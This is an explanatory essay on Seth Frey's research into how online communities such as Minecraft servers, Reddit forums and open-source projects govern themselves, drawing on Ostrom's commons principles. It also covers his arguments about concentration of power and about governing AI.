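# Seth Frey on self-governing communities and the governance of AI

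## Who is Seth Frey, and what does he mean by self-governance?

Seth Frey is a computational social scientist at the University of California, Davis, who studies how groups make rules for the things they share and why some of those rules last. Most of his evidence comes from online communities such as game servers, discussion forums, wikis and open-source software projects. He is also a research director at Metagov, a nonprofit that studies and builds tools for running online groups. Metagov now also works on AI, including how people affected by AI systems could hold those in charge of the systems accountable. Frey's research is relevant to that work because he has studied how thousands of amateurs try to run their own institutions.

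Frey came to the study of self-governance from cognitive science. After a first degree at Berkeley and time at the New England Complex Systems Institute, which studies systems made of many interacting parts, he completed a doctorate at Indiana University in 2013. His early papers are about poker, flocking, and games in which players try to out-guess one another. He lists the political scientist Elinor Ostrom among the five members of his doctoral committee, and most of his later theory derives from her work. He worked as a behavioural economist at Disney Research in Zurich, held a fellowship at Dartmouth College, and joined the communication department at UC Davis in 2017. He is still an affiliate of the Ostrom Workshop, the research centre at Indiana that Elinor and Vincent Ostrom founded.

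Frey uses "institution" broadly. In *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions*, Frey, Keegan and Krafft (2019) define institutions as the rules, norms, roles and routines that people use to organise their dealings with one another. By this definition, a parliament and a chat room with a pinned list of rules are both institutions.

Frey studies online communities partly because countries are hard to compare. There are few of them, they differ in many ways at once, and nobody can rerun their histories. On his research page, he imagines copying the Earth millions of times, altering each copy slightly and replaying history, and argues that games, wikis and online communities already come close to this. Thousands of groups start from the same software, choose different rules, and leave complete records of what followed. Frey also has a civic motive, suggesting in *Online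 communities as model systems for commons governance* (2024) that the best citizens of a large democracy have "built and broken several small ones to see how they work".

An obvious weakness of the method is that a player who dislikes one game server can join another the same evening, while a farmer at the bottom of an irrigation canal has nowhere else to get water. Frey argues that lessons from one setting apply to the other because both groups face the same underlying problems of sharing.

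### The tragedy of the commons, and Ostrom's answer

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the classic statement of the sharing problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). In his parable, a pasture is open to all, and each herdsman keeps as many cattle as he can. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it but shares the damage from overgrazing with the other herdsmen.

Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose ten herdsmen share the pasture, and one more cow earns its owner 1 but does 2 worth of damage to the grass. The owner's share of the damage is 0.2, so he comes out 0.8 ahead and adds the cow. The other nine reason the same way. Once all ten have added a cow, each has gained 1 and lost 2, so they are all worse off than if nobody had added one. With ten herdsmen, the same thing happens for any cow that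 does between 1 and 10 worth of damage.

It is hard to keep people out of the pasture, and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. Economists call anything with both properties a common-pool resource. Frey and Sumner (2018), in *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, apply the idea to game servers, where every player who logs in uses up memory and bandwidth that the others need. They add two related problems, and anyone who starts an online community takes on all three. A public good, such as a free online encyclopedia, does not run down with use, but everyone would prefer that somebody else did the upkeep. Vandalism is the reverse, a "public bad" that takes no effort to produce and a great deal to clean up.

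The textbook remedies were to divide the resource into private property or to put the state in charge. But Hardin later acknowledged, in his Econlib encyclopedia entry *Tragedy of the Commons*, that some old English pastures escaped ruin because tradition limited each herdsman to a fixed number of animals. He classed these "managed commons" as socialism, which he said could be good or bad depending on the management.

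Ostrom looked closely at who the managers were. In fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems around the world, she and her colleagues found users who had written and enforced their own limits, in some cases for centuries, without selling the resource off or handing it to a government. Her laboratory experiments point to communication as one reason Hardin's account fails. Anonymous people who could not talk to each other overharvested, much as he predicted. When the experimenters let them talk, they took less and earned more, although nothing they said was binding.

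The best-known field comparison comes from rural Nepal, where researchers studied more than 100 irrigation systems, some run by farmers and some by the state. According to Frey and colleagues' summary, the self-governing systems were better able to respond to local physical and cultural conditions. This does not mean that farmers always do better than engineers, and Ostrom warned against prescribing one arrangement everywhere.

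From the cases that lasted, Ostrom drew eight design principles. Here they are with an imagined canal to illustrate each:

1. **Clear boundaries.** Everyone knows which farms may draw water, and from which stretch of canal.
2. **Rules that fit the place.** Watering turns suit the local soil and season, and farmers who take more water do more of the repair work.
3. **A say in the rules.** Most of the farmers whom the watering rules affect can take part in changing them.
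4. **Monitoring.** Guards who answer to the farmers check both the water level and who is taking what.
5. **Graduated sanctions.** A first offence brings a small fine, and repeated theft brings something worse.
6. **Cheap ways to settle disputes.** Two neighbours can get a quick hearing nearby.
7. **Freedom to organise.** The government does not challenge the farmers' right to set up their own arrangements.
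8. **Nested layers.** Each side channel runs its own affairs, and a wider body handles the main canal.

These are regularities among survivors. They help to diagnose a group in trouble, but a group can tick all eight and still fail.

### Who gets to change the rules

Frey relies most on the third principle. Frey and colleagues use the Ostrom Workshop's division of rules into levels, which Wikipedia illustrates. Operational rules cover everyday acts, such as how to edit an article. Collective-choice rules cover how the community acts as a body, such as when it settles a conflict between editors. Constitutional rules govern how the other rules change. They argue that an institution is meaningfully participatory only if everyone in it has some route to the constitutional level. Suggestion boxes and non-binding polls don't meet this standard, because whoever runs the platform can ignore them.

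Frey and colleagues criticize an engineering tradition, which they trace to the researchers Robert Kraut and Paul Resnick, in which a designer adjusts incentives until members behave well. They concede that its textbook recommends letting members help make rules. But they object that it does so mainly because people comply more readily with rules they helped to make, an effect that a show of consultation can also achieve. They also admit that a benevolent dictator may do little harm in a small voluntary club, and that where people can easily leave, competition between communities partly substitutes for democracy. Their argument for a constitutional layer is strongest for large platforms that people cannot easily quit.

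Self-governance in the full sense is an arrangement in which the people bound by the rules can make, change and enforce them. Frey does not always use the term this way. He and Sumner describe more than 5,000 servers for the building game Minecraft as "self-governing", yet by default each server's founder makes every decision alone and pays all the bills. They mean that each server is independent of the others and sets its own rules. One person can still rule an independent server, so evidence that independent servers flourish is not yet evidence that democratic ones do.

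### Why online communities start with one owner

Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder and a frequent co-author of Frey's, calls this one-person default "implicit feudalism". In a short essay, *Implicit Feudalism* (2021), he compares the online groups he has known with his mother's garden club. The club has eight pages of bylaws that tell members how to proceed when they disagree. Hardly any online group has an equivalent. The founder holds the power and picks any successors, and a member who objects can complain or leave.

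Part of the explanation is that a community starts with one member, who has to hold the password. In his 2024 book *Governable Spaces*, Schneider traces how that starting point became a norm. The bulletin boards of the late 1970s and 1980s usually ran on a computer in somebody's home. The host could shut the board down and might face legal trouble over what users posted. LambdaMOO, an early text-based world, gave its users a petition system for making rules, but in 1996 its administrators took back a veto because they would be held responsible for the machine it ran on. Software permissions follow the same hierarchy. On GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, whoever creates a project owns it until they transfer it.

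None of this explains Facebook or Reddit, where groups run on the company's machines and a group's founder supplies no hardware. Schneider argues that platforms came to reward volunteer moderators with power. America Online once gave them cheaper access, which drew scrutiny from the US Department of Labor, and later platforms instead offered moderators control over their groups. This reading is plausible, but habit and convenience could also explain much of the pattern, and Schneider himself acknowledges that habit may play a role.

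The default is feudal more because groups lack a ready-made way to move on from a single founder than because they start with one. The popular platforms have no built-in elections or juries, so a group that wants them must improvise. Some have managed it. The developers of Debian, a free operating system, elect their leader under a written constitution. Guido van Rossum gave up his role as "benevolent dictator" of the Python programming language in 2018. Its developers then used the process they already trusted for proposing and adopting changes to choose a new form of government, an elected council of five.

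Frey and Schneider use the term "effective voice" for what members lack under the feudal default. They define it as speech that has a binding effect through a transparent process, such as a vote to remove an administrator. A thread of angry complaints doesn't qualify because it has no binding effect.

Schneider does not want every group to become a democracy. He grants that one-person rule can make sense early in a community's life, and he points out that Debian's elected government depends on the Linux kernel, the core of the system, which is itself run by a dictator. His case is weaker because he assumes democratic communities are valuable and declines to ask whether they perform better. He calls much of his argument "untested supposition". Frey's studies of game servers and open-source projects can supply some of the missing tests.

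### Metagov, and what Frey has said about AI

Metagov grew out of a 2019 Harvard Law School seminar called "Governing Virtual Worlds" and became an independent nonprofit in January 2020. Its name is short for metagovernance, the governing of governance, as when a platform's design determines what institutions its users can build and how those institutions interact. The organisation runs a weekly seminar and an online community of researchers and practitioners, and its research directors, including Frey, lead grant-funded projects. Its funders include the US National Science Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and many cryptocurrency organisations.

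Frey helped to write an early statement of Metagov's programme, *Modular Politics* (Schneider, De Filippi and colleagues, 2021), which proposes that communities should be able to assemble a government from software parts, such as a jury or a term limit, and carry the parts from one platform to another. He and his co-authors concede that the same parts could build an oppressive regime, and only "suspect" that the overall result would be more accountable than what exists. The Civic Tech Field Guide's list of Metagov projects now includes CommunityRule, a web app for drafting a group's rules, and several AI projects. Some of those concern "public AI", which Metagov describes as AI built as accountable public infrastructure. Another produced Metagov's 2025 document on the collective governance of AI.

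Frey's own work on AI is much more limited. His CV lists about 45 peer-reviewed publications, nearly all on human reasoning and communities. Only one has AI in its title, a 2025 conference paper on risk assessment and disclosure in open-source AI, whose first author is his doctoral student Mahasweta Chakraborti. A few others use AI as a research tool, analysing written rules with language-processing software, but do not address how it should be governed. The CV also lists a 2024 talk on online self-governance at the AI Objectives Institute and a $50,000 award in 2026 from an incubator that backs ten projects. The incubator's premise, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort*, is that AI "could strengthen democracy rather than erode it".

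Metagov's publications cannot fill that gap on their own, because many people write under its name. A position Metagov takes on AI is evidence of Frey's view only where he signed the text or has argued the same thing himself. His studies of servers and forums may well have implications for AI, but he has not drawn or endorsed most of them.

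## What has he found by studying communities that run themselves?

Frey's most consistent finding is that online communities have more rules as they grow. He and his co-authors found this on game servers and discussion forums, and also found that open-source projects add to their written rules over time. The evidence that the extra rules spread power more widely is weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite.

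### Five thousand Minecraft servers

Minecraft lets anyone run a private copy of its world on their own computer and invite strangers in. Frey and Sumner used a program to contact 370,000 of these servers several times a day between November 2014 and November 2016. They excluded professional servers, which exist to make money, and servers that were offline, lasted less than a month or didn't fully report their rules. The median server among the remaining 5,216 lasted eight weeks.

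Administrators govern these servers mainly by installing plugins, small free programs that enforce a rule automatically. Lockette, for example, gives players private storage that thieves can't open, and LogBlock keeps a public history of every object, which makes vandals easier to catch. Frey and Sumner counted each server's governance plugins and sorted them by the problem each one addressed: bad behaviour, scarce computing power or scarce goods inside the game. They also sorted them by method, such as strengthening the administrator, spreading information, or helping players talk or trade.

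They measured success by counting regulars, the players who came back at least once a week for four weeks in a row, and comparing that count with the number of players the administrator had made room for. Four regulars is a better result on a server built for four than on one built for a hundred. Only 35% of administrators attracted more than one regular, and fewer than 5% attracted more than four.

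Among the 1,837 servers that had at least minimal success, each additional governance plugin was associated with room for about 6% more players. Having more rules, or rules that covered more kinds of problem, was also associated with having more regular players, but only as servers got larger. This fits Ostrom's view that institutions grow complicated because their problems are complicated. If rules accumulated only to entrench whoever was in charge, there would be little reason to expect servers with more rules to do better.

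Ostrom's theory also predicts that a mix of rule types should help, but the results support this prediction less well. When Frey and Sumner put all their measures into one model, variety of rule types became a disadvantage on larger servers. They suspect that the measures overlap too much to separate their effects, which is plausible but leaves the prediction unconfirmed.

Frey and Sumner also argue that the rules help servers keep their regulars, because no server can keep them while vandals or overloaded hardware are ruining the game. But plugins weren't assigned at random, and Frey and Sumner concede that a large group of regulars might lead an administrator to install more rules, or that a charismatic administrator might both attract regulars and install more rules.

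### Reddit and World of Warcraft

Frey, Zhong and colleagues (2022) checked whether the pattern held elsewhere. In *Governing online goods*, they compared 9,855 Minecraft servers with 67,462 forums on the discussion site Reddit and 45 unofficial servers for the role-playing game World of Warcraft. The median Minecraft server had 7 governance plugins, the median Reddit forum had 7 written rules, and the median World of Warcraft server had 81 written rules.

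On Reddit and Minecraft, larger and more active communities had more rules. Older World of Warcraft servers also had more rules, but age alone made no clear difference in Minecraft and had a slightly negative effect on Reddit. These mixed results for age may be partly due to the Reddit sample, which covered only forums that used a fairly new feature for posting rules. The models explained between 7% and 17% of the variation in rule counts, so a community's size and activity are weak predictors of how many rules it has.

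Frey and colleagues also looked at how the rules were worded. About 83.5% told people what they should or must do without naming a penalty, such as an instruction never to share account details. Another 8% only offered guidance, and the remaining one in twelve or so named a consequence, such as a ban for using hacked software. The researchers see a general reluctance to back rules with punishment, but that is hard to infer from wording alone, since a moderator can ban someone under a rule that never mentions bans.

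The exact shares are also uncertain. The 17 people who first labelled the rules by hand agreed only modestly more often than they would have by chance. The team then kept the five whose labels came closest to its own, and used their labels to train the software that labelled the rest. Even those five fell well short of the usual standard for agreement on this question.

### Taking a rule apart

This work uses institutional grammar, a method for splitting written rules into parts that Ostrom and the political scientist Sue Crawford set out in 1995. In the rule "The technical committee must ratify the development roadmap," the role is the technical committee, the action is ratifying, and the object is the roadmap. "Must" is the deontic, the word that shows whether the action is allowed, advised or required. Software can do much of the splitting, and researchers can then compare documents that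 have little else in common.

Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, with Frey as last author, applied the method to open-source projects in *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025). Many projects on GitHub keep their constitution in a file called GOVERNANCE.md beside the code. GitHub stores every past version of the file, so the team could compare the first and latest versions from 637 projects. They sorted the roles in these files into 20 types and the actions into seven.

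They used two main measures. The first is the number of types that appear in at least two rules. The second is entropy, which reflects how widely the rules are spread across types. It is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each type's share of the rules.

Suppose a project has six rules about maintainers, who look after the code, and two about contributors. The two role types have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81 bits. If the project rewrites the file so that maintainers, contributors, reviewers and a steering committee have two rules each, it still has eight rules, but it now has four role types and the entropy is 2 bits.

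The real changes were much smaller:

| Average number of types per project | First version | Latest version | Change | Change at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | 3.46 | 3.95 | +0.48 | +0.22 |
| Actions | 3.86 | 4.46 | +0.60 | +0.23 |
| Deontics | 1.14 | 1.15 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

The last column corrects for later files tending to be longer by drawing the same number of rules from each version. The correction removes more than half of the rise in roles and actions, but the rest is still statistically distinguishable from zero, unlike the small changes in deontics. On average, projects named more kinds of people and tasks without making their rules stricter. Permissions such as "can" outnumbered prohibitions such as "cannot" by about 40 to 1.

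Entropy rose too, from 1.78 to 1.87 bits for roles and from 1.91 to 1.98 for actions. Noori and colleagues take this to mean that projects spread their rules more evenly, but entropy also rises when a project adds types of roles or actions. For example, eight rules split four and four between two roles give 1 bit, while eight rules split four, two and two among three roles give 1.5 bits, although the second split is less even.

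### Problems with the open-source study

The figure of 637 projects overstates the evidence about change. The stated method requires the two versions of a file to come from different days, yet the median gap between them is 0 days. Only 279 projects have versions from different days, and the results appear to be based on those, since the role counts use 244 projects and the action counts use 266.

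One of the reliability figures is also impossible as reported. Two authors labelled the same 50 actions, and the paper gives their agreement as 82% and their Cohen's kappa as 0.92. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance: (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). With no chance agreement, 82% would give a kappa of 0.82, and any chance agreement would lower it (to about 0.78 if chance agreement were 20%). Either one of the reported figures is wrong or they describe different sets of labels. Agreement of 82% would still be respectable, so the discrepancy weakens confidence in the write-up more than it weakens the findings.

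A more important discrepancy concerns the share of rules about authority. In the text, Noori and colleagues report that it fell by 3.9 percentage points, and they suggest "a move away from concentrated decision rights". But their table shows a fall of only 0.17 points, with a margin of error of about two points either way. They also describe the mix of actions as stable in both the table's caption and the discussion section, so the claim that decision rights became less concentrated has little support.

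The share of rules about project leaders didn't clearly change either. The share about oversight bodies rose from 1.6% to 2.7%, but the authors acknowledge that with about twenty categories to test, some results will look significant by chance.

The paper's title describes a transition from founders to communities, but the study starts with projects that already have a governance file and treats the file as a sign that the transition is under way. A founder can write a long, detailed file that leaves every final decision to the founder. Projects also keep important rules elsewhere, such as in contribution guides or the software settings that control who can approve code.

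### Do projects follow the rules?

Frey had already helped to test how written rules relate to practice. In *Do We Run How We Say We Run?*, Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues (2023) studied 208 projects in the Apache Incubator, where the Apache Software Foundation mentors young open-source projects and then either accepts them ("graduation") or retires them. They collected 422 rules from Apache's policies and about 724,000 emails from the projects' public mailing lists. They then used software to identify recurring activities in the emails and match them to 42 governance topics, such as licensing and voting.

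The number of rules Apache had written on a topic was not significantly correlated with the amount of routine activity projects devoted to it (the correlation was 0.23). For example, developers put a lot of work into fixing bugs and handling patches, but Apache has few rules about either.

On topics where Apache had many rules, developers described their activities in language closer to the official wording, with a correlation of 0.74. Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that projects absorb the rules on heavily regulated topics, but developers can use the language of the rules without following them. Some of the correlation may also come from how the researchers scored similarity. They compared each activity with every rule on its topic and kept the closest match, so topics with more rules had more chances of a close match.

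None of the most heavily regulated topics, such as licensing and committees, clearly improved a project's chance of graduating. Voting was a partial exception. Projects whose discussion of votes stayed close to Apache's procedure graduated more often, and this held after the researchers removed rules that apply only at the end of the programme. Projects that spent more time on progress reports graduated less often, probably because Apache asks struggling projects to report more. But reporting can also be a burden. A small project called Apache Gossip had trouble keeping up with it, and Apache eventually retired the project.

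These were mostly a foundation's rules for the projects it mentors, so the study offers less evidence about how well communities follow rules they wrote themselves. It is still a good reason not to treat a growing governance file as proof that a project runs differently day to day.

### Strong administrators and stalled debates

Frey's game research complicates the simple case for democracy. Frey and Sumner write that their findings support the idea that communities "benefit from a strong administrator". Noori and colleagues later summarised the research as showing that the most successful communities gave their administrators even more power.

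The original statistics don't support a claim that strong. Larger servers did use more plugins that strengthened the administrator, but those plugins had no significant link with the number of regulars on small or large servers.

A follow-up offers better support for the stronger claim. Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022), in *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, tracked rule changes on 14,859 Minecraft servers using the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. The equation splits any change in how common a rule is into the part that comes from successful communities having more of the rule and the part that comes from everything else, such as administrators copying their neighbours.

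Suppose two servers are the same size, one with four administrator plugins and one with two. If the first grows to three times the size of the second, the average number of these plugins per player rises from 3 to 3.5, although neither server has changed its rules. Zhong and colleagues found a strong effect of this kind for rules that strengthen administrators and for rules that spread information, but other forces counteracted the increase in administrator rules.

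Some evidence links administrator power to success on Minecraft servers. But servers have one ruler by default, so these studies compare rulers with more tools to rulers with fewer, and can't show how an elected government would have done. Frey and Sumner suggest that the result may be explained by how easily players can leave, citing the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that tyrants who have to compete for subjects may govern well. If so, the finding doesn't apply to places that people can't easily leave.

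Open participation also has problems. Amy Zhang helped to write a study of Wikipedia's Requests for Comment, a process for settling disputes about articles as well as policies. The process depends on a neutral editor stepping in to make the final decision, and often nobody does. According to Vice's *A Third of Wikipedia Discussions Are Stuck in Forever Beefs*, the researchers examined 7,316 requests from 2011 to 2017. Editors formally closed about 58% of them, and almost 80% of the others, or about a third of the total, went stale. MIT News lists excessive bickering and poorly worded arguments among the causes. Noori and colleagues, who include Zhang, cite the study as finding that editors abandon a third of policy proposals, although the requests also covered disputes about articles.

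### What carries over to AI

None of these studies measures the effect of an AI system on a community. *A Human Behavioral Baseline for Collective Governance in Software Projects* (Noori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a workshop version of the open-source study, comes closest. Its governance files end in mid-2022, before projects widely used AI to manage their work, and the authors offer them as a baseline for later comparisons. Researchers could check whether authority becomes more concentrated once AI tools review code, sort bug reports and decide what is ready for release. The authors also suggest tracking who approves changes and how long contributors wait for a first review. These extra measures matter because an AI reviewer could gain a great deal of influence without anyone editing the governance file.

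In the same paper, Frey and his co-authors suggest using institutional grammar on the prompts that steer AI agents. People govern AI systems partly through written instructions, just as they govern online communities partly through written rules. There are other similarities that the paper doesn't develop. AI services run on limited computing power, as Minecraft servers do, and the company that builds an AI system starts out with nearly all the control, much as the founder of a server does.

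But a Minecraft plugin applies its rule the same way every time, while a language model may not follow an instruction correctly, or at all. This means the software, as well as the people, can depart from the written rules. Most chatbot users also never meet one another, so they have no equivalent of the regulars who return each week and could organise to change the rules.

People also can't always leave an AI system they dislike. They can switch chatbots, but a job applicant can't opt out of the system an employer uses to screen candidates. Almost anyone can start a Minecraft server, but only a few companies can afford to train a leading AI model. That weakens the competition that might keep a powerful administrator in check, and it means researchers don't have thousands of similar cases to compare. Those companies also make many of their decisions in private, with no public file history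 like the one that made the GitHub study possible.

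## Why does he think better technology is not enough for democracy?

Frey has helped design software for self-governance, but he doubts that software alone will spread power. On his blog, Enfascination, he argues that new tools also help the people who already hold power, and that automating the work of running a group could weaken the group. The posts are more speculative than his papers, and he warns that he revises them without notice.

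### Whom does a new tool help faster?

Frey's post *Why decentralization is always ripe for co-optation* begins with cryptocurrency, digital money that works without a central bank. He recalls that in 2011 people expected it to undermine nation-states by letting any community create its own money. A decade later, he thought it mostly helped people who were already wealthy evade taxes, launder money and manipulate markets. Banks had adopted it as another investment, and governments liked being able to trace it. He gives no figures for these claims.

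He sees the same pattern in online media. Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, argued that the internet would empower huge numbers of small creators. Anita Elberse countered in her 2013 book *Blockbusters* that it had made the biggest hits even bigger. Frey thinks both were right, because those on top can also use a tool that is open to everyone. He therefore prefers to ask about any new technology, "who will it help faster?"

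Suppose a commercial platform has 100 times as many members as a cooperative, and a new tool helps both grow. If the cooperative doubles every year while the platform grows by 10%, the cooperative catches up in about eight years. If the platform grows faster than the cooperative, the gap widens, even though the tool has helped both.

Frey goes further, claiming that challengers "can't grow faster than the already grown." That is too strong, since small organisations often grow faster than large ones, as Facebook did when it overtook MySpace. But a challenger that wins this way may become the next dominant company, so growth alone doesn't spread power.

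He concludes that a system has to counter the build-up of power actively and repeatedly, as taxes do. The one candidate he names from the cryptocurrency world is quadratic voting, in which the total cost of a person's votes rises with the square of their number. One vote costs 1 credit and ten votes cost 100, so a person with 100 times as many credits gets only ten times as many votes.

Quadratic voting fails if one person can open many accounts, because 100 credits spread over 100 accounts buy 100 votes. The system needs a way to check that each account belongs to a different person. Technologists have proposed decentralised identity systems that would do this while protecting people's privacy. Frey objects that an existing institution could adopt the identity checks without the privacy protections, giving it a better way to track people.

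### Does basketball show that power always concentrates?

Frey's main evidence comes from sport. Basketball leagues want evenly matched teams, because predictable games drive fans away, and they can change their own rules to promote balance. If teams with an advantage gain more of it even there, he argues, nobody should expect power to become more evenly shared on its own.

In *Super-teams or fair leagues?*, Sawyer and Frey (2020) analysed more than 60,000 games from four professional leagues, looking for cycles in which team A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If three teams play each other once, a cycle occurs 25% of the time when every game is a coin toss, but only 16% of the time when the stronger team has an 80% chance of winning each game. Fewer cycles therefore mean a clearer ranking. They compared the real results with randomly shuffled ones and found that basketball had become more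 predictable over time.

They call this a "possible failure" by the leagues to control their strongest teams, but on his blog Frey treats it as proof that concentration is "deeply endemic". The evidence doesn't prove that, because predictable results don't show that strong teams gained influence over the rules, which is what "capture" means in the paper's subtitle. Results might also have become even more predictable if the leagues had done nothing.

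Basketball is also an extreme case. *How often does the best team win?* (2017) rates the four big North American leagues on a scale from 0, where every result is certain in advance, to 1, where every game is a coin toss. When the better team plays at home, baseball scores 0.79, ice hockey 0.73, American football 0.55 and the National Basketball Association (NBA) 0.47.

A newer analysis gives mixed evidence for the trend. Li, Xu and Hu (2026), in *When Do Sports Leagues Stop Being Competitive?*, used match results to estimate how far apart teams were in underlying ability, and found that the NBA had switched back and forth between more and less balanced periods. English football's Premier League fits Frey's account better because it became more unequal in 2005/06 and, apart from one season, stayed that way until their data ended in 2020. But Frey's argument is about those who stay on top,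 and five different clubs won the title in those years despite the inequality.

The sports evidence also fits poorly with his comparison with taxes. Davis, Ransom and colleagues (2026), in *Market Size Disparity Moderates Competitive Balance Interventions in US Sports Leagues*, studied the four big leagues from 1967 to 2023. Revenue sharing, in which richer teams subsidise poorer ones, had little effect. Luxury taxes, which penalise teams for spending too much on players, seemed to make leagues less balanced where teams came from cities of very different sizes.

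Combining a cap on player spending with a minimum did help, but only where the cities were similar in size, and further tests suggested that the minimum accounted for most of the benefit. With only four leagues, Davis and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of city size from differences between the sports. Still, their results suggest that active intervention can work, and that taxing the top may be the wrong way to intervene.

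### Does the argument carry over to technology?

Every win in a league is another team's loss, whereas a technology can make everyone better off. This difference weakens Frey's analogy. But leagues also have a central body that can rewrite the rules for all their teams, and the technology industry has none. This makes his worry more serious, because concentration should be harder to prevent without such a body.

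Evidence from the internet supports him more directly. In *Internet Centralization*, a draft for the body that sets internet standards, Nottingham (2023) observes that power over the internet keeps becoming concentrated even though its design is decentralised. The technologist Robin Berjon gives the example of the web, where anyone can publish a page and link to any other, but a company that controls search or browsers can still control what people find.

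Cryptocurrency has similar problems. DSHR's Blog (2023) quotes three economists at the Bank for International Settlements who describe a "decentralisation illusion" in finance built on cryptocurrency. They argue that somebody still has to make strategic decisions, and that the methods these systems use to agree on transactions tend to concentrate power. Their argument doesn't depend on who makes it, though the Bank's owners are central banks, which have reasons to dislike a rival form of money.

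Frey's co-author Schneider is more hopeful, arguing in *Web3 Is the Opportunity We Have Had All Along* that cryptocurrency has unsettled assumptions about who should own and govern shared assets. People sometimes accept changes that seem technological when they would resist the same changes if they seemed political. A new tool could therefore create an opening for reform even if it does not itself distribute power more widely. Frey's question still applies, since established companies can use the opening too.

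### The unpopular hypothesis

Frey has a second, more unusual objection to democratic technology. Organisers have an old saying that freedom is an endless meeting, and technologists usually respond by trying to shorten the meeting. Frey uses the term "the popular hypothesis" for the idea that technology should fix democracy by making it more efficient.

In *The unpopular hypothesis of democratic technology*, he asks whether the tedious work is part of what makes self-governance succeed. People who take notes, settle agendas and chase each other for decisions get to know one another and learn how to get things done in a group. Unlike a computer program, an organisation exists for its members and needs their agreement, so on this view the slow work of reaching agreement is part of the organisation's job.

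His example comes from Elinor Ostrom and Ganesh Shivakoti's research on irrigation in Nepal. Farmers there had to keep repairing their dirt canals. After the state paid to replace these with sturdy concrete ones, the farmers stopped sharing water fairly. Frey thinks that by maintaining the canals, they had been "maintaining an obligation to each other".

A loss of bargaining power could also explain these events. Farmers at the top of a canal get the water first, but a dirt canal takes many people to repair, so they have a reason to leave enough water for the farmers below. A concrete canal needs less repair, which removes that reason. If this is what happened, bonding would not have replaced the bargaining power that the farmers at the bottom lost.

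If shared work matters because it builds trust, a group could automate its chores and find other ways to do that. But if it matters because the powerful depend on it, automation could take away ordinary members' leverage. Reddit's volunteer moderators, for example, once forced out a chief executive through a coordinated protest, which would have been harder if the company hadn't relied on their labour.

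Frey applied his hypothesis to language models in *What if governance technologies are the last thing we need?* (2025). He writes that if people benefit more from taking notes than from having them, widespread AI summaries "may not serve us". He also sees dull work as a test of character, because members learn whom they can rely on by watching who does it. Some might object that people could learn the same things from more meaningful work, but he answers that skills may not transfer so easily and that drudgery earns a particular respect. In the shared houses he has known, people appreciated whoever cleaned the toilets more than whoever cleaned the kitchen.

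A harder objection is that long meetings shut out people with little time. A parent with two jobs can't spend every Tuesday evening debating bylaws, so the decisions fall to people who can. The tedious work then trains and bonds a small group, while everyone else becomes less familiar with how the community runs. *PolicyKit* (Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein, 2020) describes a similar problem online, where governing by hand puts a heavy burden on a few people, some of whom burn out and leave.

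Frey wants institutions to require something of everyone, but a voluntary online group can't make anyone turn up. The Nepali farmers did the work because their crops depended on it. He still sees a role for technology in training newcomers, building habits and making the endless meeting more bearable, which might help busy people take part. He doesn't say how a group should share the remaining work.

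He also overstates the case when he suggests that a group's structure "can be virtually anything" if its members are well trained and motivated. Such members still can't remove a bad administrator without a procedure for doing so. If he were right, it would be hard to see why he has spent years counting the rules of game servers, or why anyone should replace implicit feudalism, the default in which a group's founder holds nearly all the power.

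### Giving members a vote that counts

*Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020) builds on the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1970 that people unhappy with an organisation can either leave ("exit") or speak up ("voice"). The paper distinguishes "affective" voice, which expresses feelings or tries to persuade, as in a debate, from "effective" voice, which decides the outcome, as in a vote.

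Social media has made leaving and complaining very easy. But someone who quits one Facebook group usually stays on Facebook, and the company may learn something from the departure that is useful for advertising. Muting another user changes what one person sees but not the group. Frey and Schneider don't think effective voice is always better than affective voice, and they worry that too many formal mechanisms could lead groups to neglect the work of reaching consensus.

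They still suggest several ways to give members more of it:

- rules that bind administrators as well as members
- elections to choose and remove administrators
- petitions that require action once enough people sign
- a referendum on how a group is run when it reaches a certain size

Madrid's online platform offers a partial model for petitions. If 1% of the city's population supports a proposal, the council must consider it but can reject it.

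Facebook's 2009 user vote on a change to its policies was less encouraging. The result would bind the company only if 30% of active users, or about 60 million people, took part, and about 600,000 (0.3%) did. Frey and Schneider wonder whether people were lazy, unaware of the vote, bored by the subject or unhappy with both options. The threshold is at least as much to blame, because a company risks little by offering a binding vote if it requires a high enough turnout.

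### Changing a rule in *Modular Politics*

*Modular Politics*, the proposal by Frey and his co-authors for building a government from software parts, could give members this kind of power. A group could inspect the code of each part, or "module", and change its settings, such as how long an elected leader serves.

Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary social media group in which several thousand people discuss sculpture. The group changes its rules like this:

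1. The founders set the group up so that members can propose changes, which pass if a majority of active members vote for them.
2. Some members post pictures that others find obscene, and the group votes to ban certain content. The founders enforce the bans carelessly and don't explain their decisions.
3. A member proposes adding a jury module, and the majority agrees.
4. From then on, when somebody flags a post, the software hides it and asks five randomly chosen volunteers to judge it. Jurors who want it gone must name the rule it broke. If any of them objects to removing it, the post comes back.
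5. A minority finds the juries too strict but can't win a vote to abolish them. It does win a vote to publish statistics on the juries' decisions. These show which rules confuse jurors, so members clarify the rules and juries remove fewer posts.

This is effective voice in Frey and Schneider's sense, because at step 3 the members take a power away from the founders without needing their agreement.

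However, everything depends on step 1. Schneider and colleagues specify that all permissions ultimately come from the platform's administrators, who decide what members can govern. An owner could withhold from members the power to change the rules, or keep the modules that help with moderation and drop those that limit the owner. Nothing in the software prevents this kind of co-optation, which Frey describes on his blog.

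Zhang, another of the paper's authors, had already built something similar called PolicyKit, which works with the chat service Slack and with Reddit. Each group starts out deciding changes to its rules by majority vote. Members can then vote, for instance, to require at least ten voters for any later change. But a current administrator has to install PolicyKit and give it access, so the people with the most power to lose must first agree to it.

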